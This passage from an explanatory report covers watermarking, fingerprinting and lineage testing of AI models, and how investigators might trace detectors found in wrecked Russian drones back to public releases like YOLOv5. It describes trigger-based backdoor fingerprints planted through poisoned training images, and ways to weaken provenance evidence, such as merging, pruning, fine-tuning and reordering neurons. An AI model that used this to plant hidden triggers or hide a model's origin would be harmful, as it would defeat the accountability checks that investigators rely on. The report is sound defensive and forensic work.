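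These figures are too pessimistic for an investigator who has the whole model, because they measure the chance of recognising a single passage and an investigator can generate thousands. If the detector flags 29 percent of 1,000 passages, when it should flag only 5 percent of unmarked text, that is strong evidence of a watermark. The investigator would still have to run unmarked models through the same test, because passages from one model resemble each other and the 5 percent rate may not hold for every model.

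Merging would also harm a direct test of the weights less than a test of the model's text. Averaging a marked model with the unmarked original halves the noise, which then shows less in the text. But this halves both the numerator and the denominator of T, so T stays the same. If the other model in the merge was trained differently, the difference between the two would dilute T much as fine-tuning does.

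Later work has made text marks more durable without solving the problem. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, used a newer Llama model with 8 billion weights and a stricter setting that flags 1 percent of unmarked text. Fine-tuning cut detection from about 98 percent to 15–25 percent on the subject of the new training and 28–40 percent on other subjects. Their new method for adding the mark blends the model with its unmarked original at each training step, checks whether the blend still writes marked text, and adjusts the weights accordingly. When models were merged with one common method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51.

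Marks that examiners read directly from the weights have done better in their developers' own tests. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a code spread thinly over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a language model. Adding the code took a tenth of a second on one data-centre processor, and the developers could read all of it without error after fine-tuning. The code is intended to help a company that keeps its weights on its own servers recognise a stolen copy. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* reports that its mark survived every fine-tuning test, though most of the tests used small image classifiers.

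Fingerprints that rely on secret inputs have had similar results. *Echoes of ownership* (2026) tested one in models that take both pictures and text, after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantisation. The fingerprint survived better than earlier ones, although pruning weakened it.

### Marks in object detectors

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers and language models. *A Black-Box Watermarking Modulation for Object Detection Models* noted that no effective method existed for object detectors and proposed a fingerprint for them. Two later studies tested YOLOv5, the network that CSIS linked to the V2U drone. Both used aerial pictures, which are much closer to a drone's view than ordinary photographs are.

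*Copyright Verification and Traceability for Remote Sensing Object Detection Models* (2025) describes a detector that has a fingerprint and also a code stored in its weights. The researchers made the fingerprint by pasting a small pattern, such as a black-and-white grid 25 pixels wide, into 4 percent of the training pictures and labelling the spot "airplane". The trained detector then drew an airplane box around the pattern. The researchers counted a model as marked if it did this for more than 70 percent of the patterns. After 30 more rounds of training on the original pictures, the lowest rate was still above 91 percent, and more than 99 percent of the code in the weights was intact.

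The 2026 study hides its code in the relative size of paired weights. Training makes the first weight in a pair larger than the second by a set margin to encode a 1, and smaller to encode a 0. Several pairs represent each bit. The method suits a model that will be quantised (compressed by rounding its weights) for a small computer, because rounding seldom changes which of two clearly different numbers is larger. The code was fully readable after 100 rounds of further training, and the study reports that it resists quantisation. The detector's accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

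An unmarked detector matches about half of such a code by luck. The researchers call a model marked if it matches at least 75 percent. The risk of a false match at that threshold depends on the code's length. An unmarked model would pass about 3 or 4 times in 1,000 tests with a 32-bit code, and less than once in a trillion with a 256-bit code.

These results are encouraging for drones, but the two studies are closely related, since researchers at Yangzhou University took part in both. The further training also kept the detectors on much the same task. A weapon builder would probably give the detector a new list of objects to find, which changes the size of YOLOv5's output layer. Both studies put their codes in the part of the network that positions the boxes, because small changes there do little harm to accuracy. Earlier layers would be better for tracing, since builders normally keep them,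 but marks there are more likely to make the detector worse.

Marks for more general vision models may eventually help. *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) marks the large image models that developers fine-tune for many tasks, including detection. The mark is in the numbers the model computes internally for a secret set of pictures, and it is designed to persist in working copies of the model. Chistyakova and Pautov work at a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences, so the techniques are known in Russia too.

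Some robots run models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. For these models, *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes that the owner replace one component of the suspect model with a secret version and check whether the rest of the model responds to it. The owner could do this with a complete copy of the model recovered from a drive, but not if it could only send the model inputs and see the outputs.

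### The same mark for every download

A developer who marks a model and publishes it gives every downloader the same mark. If an examiner found the mark in a Russian drone, it would prove that the drone's detector descended from that release. Like a chip's part number, which is the same on every unit, the mark would not identify who downloaded the model.

A mark could still help date a detector. If a developer used a new mark for each version of a model, nobody could have built the detector before the version with its mark was released, much as a missile can't have been assembled before the date coded on its chips.

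An investigator may not need a mark if the builder left the model unchanged or fine-tuned it only lightly. A mark is most useful when the builder has altered the model heavily or when the developer wants to tell recipients apart.

### A separate mark for each recipient

To identify a recipient, the developer has to give each one a slightly different copy and record who received which. *Copyright Verification and Traceability for Remote Sensing Object Detection Models* does this with the code in the weights, which the developer generates separately for each buyer and stores in a database. When a pirated copy turns up, the developer looks for the closest match. Some buyer will always be the closest match, even if the model came from somewhere else, so the developer first checks the fingerprint to confirm that the model is its own.

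A signature must be long enough to give each recipient a different one. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) puts a 10-bit signature in each copy of a model. An examiner reads it by running the model on secret inputs. Ten bits allow 1,024 signatures, and if all of them were in use, an error in one bit would point to the wrong recipient. Giving a separate signature to each of the roughly three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b would take at least 22 bits, and more to allow for errors.

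Marking three million copies, at a tenth of a second each, would occupy one data-centre processor for about three and a half days, so processing power would not be the main obstacle. But the developer would have to require an account for every download, and hosting websites would have to serve a different file to each user. Copies on other sites that mirror a popular model would all carry the mark of whoever made the first copy.

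Several recipients can also work together, comparing their copies to learn something about the marks and combining the copies to weaken them. The investigator may then find traces of several recipients, or no trace clear enough to name anyone. With the random noise used in the T test, mixing ten copies equally would reduce each recipient's T only by a factor of about three, so large marks can survive some collusion. Developers can also design codes so that a group's combined copy still points to at least one member, but such codes have to be longer.

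Even if a mark unique to each recipient's copy stays intact, it identifies only the first recipient. If Meta had given each researcher approved for the original LLaMA a differently marked copy, it could probably have found out whose copy leaked. If the Chinese team that built ChatBIT used the leaked weights, the same mark in ChatBIT would have led to that researcher, not the team. The researcher might have been careless or had the weights stolen, just as a distributor may have sold a Jetson to an honest shop.

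Personal marks would work best for models that a company supplies to a few known customers. A drone maker that licenses a detector to five armies could mark each army's copy differently, and if one turned up in an enemy weapon, the company would know which army to ask. Open-weight developers let anyone copy their models, and most of their users would have no reason to accept a personal mark.

### Whether developers mark their models

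No major open-weight developer appears to have announced a mark of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most widely downloaded language-model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and of popular image and video generators. They found no mention of a method for tracing the models. Their survey ends in October 2025, so it does not cover later releases such as Meta's Muse Glimmer.

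A developer may not disclose that it has marked a model, since secrecy protects the mark. But an investigator who finds an altered model in a weapon then cannot know which companies to ask. The developer could announce that a mark exists without revealing where it is.

Developers have little incentive to watermark or fingerprint their models. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT gains little from proving that someone used it, and if the model turned up in a weapon, the proof would also bring bad publicity. Users may worry about hidden behaviour or a loss of quality, and a company that marks its weights can expect rivals to advertise unmarked ones.

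Marks would also come too late for the object detectors in today's drones. Ultralytics does not seem to have announced a mark in YOLOv5, and drone builders whose software already works would have little reason to switch to a marked version.

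## Testing whether one model descends from another

A lineage test works even on a model that carries no identifying mark. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model resembles its parent far more closely than it would by chance.

One model descends from another if it inherits the other's weights. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* treats two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs. By this definition, a model distilled from another does not descend from it if it started from its own random weights.

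### Comparing weights number by number

The simplest test takes the same weight matrix from each model and calculates their cosine similarity. If the first matrix has the entries a₁, a₂ and so on, and the second has b₁, b₂ and so on, the cosine is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the overall sizes of the matrices, calculated as in the watermark test. Identical matrices score 1. In two unrelated random matrices, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and the score is typically about 1/√n for n entries. With a million entries it should be 0, give or take 0.001.

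A lightly fine-tuned copy scores close to 1. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by a tenth of its overall size, in a direction unrelated to the original weights, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 0.995. Even if the change is as large as the original matrix, the cosine is 0.71, about 700 times what chance would produce.

Training, however, gives even unrelated models some of the same structure, so their weights are more alike than random matrices would be. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with OpenLLaMA, which has the same design but was trained from scratch by other developers, and found a cosine of 0.089. Random matrices of the same size, about 45 million entries, would give roughly 0.00015. LLaMA-3 and Mistral, also unrelated, scored 0.158. An examiner who relied on the theory for random matrices would therefore conclude that unrelated models were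 related. The remedy is to score pairs of models known to be unrelated and check whether the suspect pair stands out from them.

Reordering a model's neurons can also defeat a test that compares weights position by position. Each neuron has a row of incoming weights in one matrix and a column of outgoing weights in the next. If someone reorders the neurons the same way in both matrices, the model gives the same answers, but the test no longer compares matching weights. When Thakur and Khoury did this to four fine-tuned models, each model's cosine similarity with its parent fell by more than 0.93. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the neurons in order, so a low cosine similarity means either that the models are unrelated or that someone has reordered the neurons in one of them.

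Compiling a detector for a Jetson creates a milder version of this problem. In YOLOv5, the weights are grouped into filters, small blocks of numbers that the network slides across the picture. After most filters, the network rescales the output by a constant learned in training. Compilers usually save this step by multiplying the constant into the filter's weights, which changes every number in the filter. If the constant is positive, it cancels out of the cosine formula, so each filter's cosine with its original stays the same. The cosine of the whole layer does change, because each filter has its own constant, so an examiner should compare compiled detectors filter by filter.

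Single filters give noisier scores. A filter in the middle of the small version of YOLOv5 has 1,152 numbers, so two unrelated filters could easily score 0.03 by chance. Averaging over the 256 filters in that layer reduces the noise to about 0.002. Filters in the first layer are less useful, because image networks tend to learn similar edge and colour detectors there, whoever trains them.

### Removing what trained models share

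Thakur and Khoury's own test deals with both shared structure and reordered neurons. It works on models made of residual blocks, which add their output to their input instead of replacing it. Nearly all large language models have this design. In the simplest case a block has a matrix W_in, which feeds its neurons, and a matrix W_out, which carries their results onward. The test multiplies them:

M = W_out W_in.

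Each entry of M is a sum over all the neurons in the block, so rearranging the neurons does not change M.

Training tends to concentrate part of M along its diagonal, the entries running from top left to bottom right. Thakur and Khoury found this pattern in six families of language models, including unrelated ones, so sharing it is not evidence of descent. They remove the pattern by subtracting the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry, then calculate the cosine similarity between what remains of M in the two models, block by block. The lineage score is the average over all blocks. In small test models, removing the pattern reduced the similarity of unrelated pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015.

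To check the method, they trained language models of about 30 million weights, altered some copies and distilled others, and scored 45 pairs.

| Model compared with a possible ancestor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copy with weights rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Copy with a merged low-rank (LoRA) adaptation | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30 to 70 percent of its weights set to zero | 0.937 |
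| Distilled model | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

The lowest score of any true descendant was 0.855, and the highest score of any other model was 0.004. The distilled models agreed with their teachers more often after distillation, but their weights showed no sign of it.

The results held up on public models. Two close descendants of LLaMA-2 scored 0.995 and 0.996, and Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same design scored almost exactly 0. (The paper's text puts all seven below 0.00005, while its table gives 0.0004 for one of them, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

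The formal guarantee is much weaker than these gaps suggest. Under the test, two models count as related if they score higher than every unrelated pair the examiner has tried. With seven unrelated models for comparison, this guarantees only that a new unrelated model has at most a one-in-eight chance of outscoring them all. To claim a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand this way, an examiner would need 999 unrelated models of the same design. For most designs nobody has trained that many, so the examiner has to argue from the size of the gap instead.

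The test also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. Its score is the same in either direction, so it can show that two models share an ancestor but not which came first.

### Which model came first

An examiner who has a third related model can often tell which of two models descends from the other. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a point in space, with one coordinate for every weight. If developers fine-tune the same parent separately to produce two children, the children move away from it in nearly unrelated directions, so the lines from the parent to the two children meet at almost a right angle. If both children have moved equally far, the three models form a triangle with angles of about 90 degrees at the parent and 45 degrees at each child. The examiner can therefore identify the parent as the model at the widest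 angle.

The test measures these angles by cosine, which is 0 for a right angle and 0.71 for an angle of 45 degrees. In real language models, the average cosine was 0.023 at the parent and 0.553 at the child.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families, using the family relations declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers. With one extra relative, it picked the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of decisions. Two earlier methods, which look for telltale statistics in each model separately, were right in 77 and 74 percent. Averaging over all available relatives raised the new method's accuracy to 99.4 percent. When every model's weights were rounded to 8 bits, as often happens on small computers, the method used all the relatives to get all 37 parent-child pairs in three families right.

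Most errors came from lopsided triangles, in which the child has barely changed and the other relative has changed a lot. The angle at the child is then also close to 90 degrees, so the two corners are hard to tell apart. The method is also less accurate, at 82 percent, when distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings. It assumes an examiner has already established that the models are related.

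Publication dates normally show whether a public model came before a detector found in a drone. Testing which model descends from the other matters more when both come from wrecks and neither has a reliable date.

### Comparing outputs

Sometimes an examiner can run a model but cannot read its weights, for instance because the file is in a compiled format or the model is on someone else's server. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares language models by their answers. One version of the test gives the suspect model and every candidate ancestor 100,000 unfinished sentences and records how often each candidate's next word differs from the suspect's. If one candidate is much closer to the suspect than the others, the test moves it to a list and repeats the comparison with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

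To decide whether a distance is unusually small, the test shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and checks how often chance produces one as small as the smallest real distance. The trials used 455 models with up to 3 billion weights and a tolerated error rate of 5 percent. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the test's list of ancestors contained both in 96 percent of trials and had 2.1 names on average.

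Testing the candidates together avoids the buildup of false alarms that comes from testing them one at a time. If an examiner compares a suspect model with 50 unrelated models separately, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. The same problem arises for anyone who checks a recovered detector against every public release.

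Some unrelated candidates are closer to the suspect than others, because models trained on similar data give similar answers. The method's guarantee assumes that they are all about equally far away. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger pools bring more unrelated candidates that resemble the true ancestor, such as other models from its family.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how serious this problem is. They gave 32 language models 250 fixed prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a country's capital, and compared the 20 words each model considered most likely to come next. The score is the share of words that two models' lists have in common. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, fine-tuned models and their parents averaged 0.39, and models that shared no weights but were trained on identical data averaged 0.48. A high score can therefore come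 from shared training data as easily as from descent.

Wu and colleagues also tested five of the small DeepSeek models that began as Qwen or Llama. The true base ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative such as a chat version of the same base. This is accurate enough to help with an army contract that mentions only "DeepSeek", since the test could show whether the delivered model came from Qwen or Llama. They say the scores should not serve as standalone proof of a model's history.

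Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that can distinguish descent from shared training data. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, and a language model predicts the later ones slightly better. The test checks whether the suspect model also predicts examples better the later they came in the developer's own training run. A model trained independently on the same examples would have seen them in a different order, so it should show no such trend. The researchers applied the test to 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of research models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a trend arising by chance was less than one in 100 million.

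The same test suggests that the documentation for the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, which researchers often use, lists the wrong version of its training dataset. The chance of a false result was about 1 in 10^60.

The test needs the order of the training examples, which few companies publish. A developer can run the test privately or release the order of a harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. The test is much harder if the investigator has only text that the suspect model wrote. Either the investigator needs hundreds of thousands of words of that text, or the developer must repeat part of the training.

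None of these output tests applies directly to object detectors, which produce boxes and labels. An examiner could show two detectors the same pictures and compare their boxes, but good detectors agree even if they are unrelated, because they find the same truck. Shared mistakes, especially unusual ones, would be better evidence of descent, though detectors trained on the same pictures may share those too.

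### The Pangu dispute

A public dispute between supporters of two Chinese models shows how hard lineage scores are to interpret. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model, called experts, run for each word. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei, in a paper posted on GitHub, of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

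A developer can turn a 14-billion-weight model into a larger one by "upcycling" it, which means copying parts of it several times to serve as experts and then continuing training. HonestAGI's paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compared how widely the weights vary in each layer rather than comparing individual weights. For each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each of four matrices, which gave four curves per model running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, where 1 is a perfect match.

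The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also tested models with known ancestry, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one, and reported that its curves still resembled its parent's.

A second piece of evidence was a notice in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which Zhang (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost. The notice shows that Huawei used Qwen's open-source code. It does not show that Huawei used Qwen's weights, since a company can train a new model with another company's code.

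Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code according to the relevant standards. That would account for the copyright notice. The lab also pointed to innovations in the model's design. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes a new way of grouping the experts so that the work spreads evenly across chips. But a developer could apply such a design to copied weights as well as to new ones, so it does not rule out copying.

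The statistic is the weakest point of the accusation, because two matrices can vary equally widely and have no entries in common. Matching curves may therefore reflect a similar design and training recipe. In Yoon and colleagues' own figures, different models in the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9, not far below the 0.927 for Pangu. The curves also have only a few dozen points each, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so the curves are more likely to match by coincidence than millions of separate weights are. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a later comparison of weight tests, found that a distribution-based method, apparently the one used against Huawei, partly saturates on models from the same series, giving them such high scores that it is hard to tell descent from family resemblance.

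After their first post, the accusers reported similar patterns in two other kinds of weight, according to sweetsky123's *LLM-Fingerprint*, a copy of their page uploaded after the original disappeared. One kind is a set of constants in the attention layers, called biases, which Qwen's earlier generations had but most other developers had dropped. If Huawei built on Qwen's code, its model could have these biases without inheriting any of Qwen's weights, but that alone would not explain why the values vary in the same way from layer to layer. The accusers concede that one or two overlaps can be coincidence but argue that there are too many here. They also cite messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu, though they admit they could not verify them.

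The evidence makes it a serious possibility that Pangu descends from Qwen, but HonestAGI's statistic cannot prove it. Both models are public, so comparing their weights directly would be a stronger test. *AWM* describes a method for this, which searches for the best way to line up the two models' weights before comparing them. It is meant to work even after long further training and upcycling. Huawei could also release copies of Pangu saved early in its training. If the model began from random numbers, those early copies would not resemble Qwen.

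*modelDNA* (2026) is a tool that compares small samples of weights without downloading whole models. In that episode, people argued for days over the bare figure of 0.927, so the tool always reports a score beside those of unrelated pairs. It describes weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model, which stops short of an accusation. An expert testifying about a recovered weapon would do well to use similar wording.

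### A detector from a wreck

The tests described here were developed mainly for language models, which have billions of weights, while the small version of YOLOv5 has about 7 million. Thakur and Khoury found the shared diagonal pattern in image networks too, and Li and colleagues identified the parent in up to 90 percent of cases among 20 image generators, but none of these studies tested an object detector. An examiner would first have to check the methods on detectors of known ancestry.

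To test whether a drone's model descends from a public release, the examiner needs an unencrypted copy of the model, every public release the builder might have started from, and several detectors of the same design trained from scratch. The number and size of the layers narrow the search, since YOLOv5 comes in five sizes and other detectors have different layouts. The examiner would leave out the final layer, which depends on the list of objects the model detects, and compare the remaining filters. Some builders freeze the early layers during fine-tuning to save time, and those filters would still match the public release except for scaling and rounding.

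If the weights of the detector in a V2U matched YOLOv5's far more closely than any unrelated detector's did, that would confirm the claim in the CSIS report and show that the weights came from Ultralytics' published release, directly or through someone else's version. If the layout matched but the weights did not, the builder probably trained the design from scratch or began from a private model.

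A match with the public weights would not identify the builder, because everyone who downloaded that release has the same weights. The examiner might learn more by also comparing the drone's detector with published fine-tuned versions. If it was much closer to one fine-tuned for aerial pictures than to the original YOLOv5, the builder probably started from that version. Far fewer people will have downloaded it, and if its publisher asked users to register, there may be a list of them.

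Casper and colleagues mention cases that current methods cannot handle, including models merged from several parents, comparisons between different designs, and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. They also warn that checking every model on a site such as Hugging Face against every other would take millions of comparisons. An investigator with one recovered detector would need far fewer, because only models with a similar layout are plausible parents.

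### Linking several wrecks

Weights may be more useful for linking wrecks to each other than for linking a wreck to a public release. This is an inference from Li and colleagues' measurements, since no one has published a comparison of weights from recovered weapons.

If the fine-tuned model files on two drones have matching hashes, the files are identical and the drones almost certainly got the model from the same source. If the files differ, comparing them directly reveals little, because any two detectors descended from YOLOv5 resemble each other. The examiner should first subtract the public weights from both, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. For compiled models, this requires estimating each filter's scaling constant and dividing it out.

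Li and colleagues found that the changes in separately fine-tuned language models had an average cosine of only 0.023. If a workshop fine-tunes YOLOv5 for one batch of drones and then trains that model further for the next batch, the second model contains both rounds of changes. If the two rounds are equally large and unrelated, the cosine between the first model's changes and the second's total changes is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A score like that would be strong evidence that one model was built on the other or that both came from a common, already fine-tuned version.

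However, 0.023 may be too low a baseline for Russian drones, because it comes from models that different groups fine-tuned for different purposes. Two workshops that trained YOLOv5 on the same strike footage to find the same vehicles might change its weights in similar directions without sharing a fine-tuned model. A laboratory could measure this effect by fine-tuning YOLOv5 several times on similar pictures, in different random orders, and comparing the weight changes. Only a score well above those from the test runs would point to a shared fine-tuned model.

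Weapons that share a model may still come from different workshops. A state research centre could supply the same detector to several companies, much as Russian defence firms receive the Platform-GNS software free from a central supplier. The workshops might also have started from the same fine-tuned model on a public website, which the examiner can check by including public versions in the comparison.

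If those explanations are ruled out, a wrecked drone whose builder is known from captured documents or factory labels could help to identify others. Drones whose detectors share its fine-tuning would probably be linked to the same builder or its software supplier, and investigators could look for further evidence, such as carrier boards from one production batch. The same comparison could test Beskrestnov's suggestion that the V2U and the Molniya share software, provided both contain neural networks of the same design.

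The test might also put versions of a model in order. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five language models three times in succession and recovered the correct order in all five cases. With detectors from drones shot down over several months, Ukrainian specialists could see whether one developer was steadily improving a single model or several developers were working separately. They could check the order against the dates the drones were shot down, although a drone may sit in a warehouse for months with an old version on its drive.
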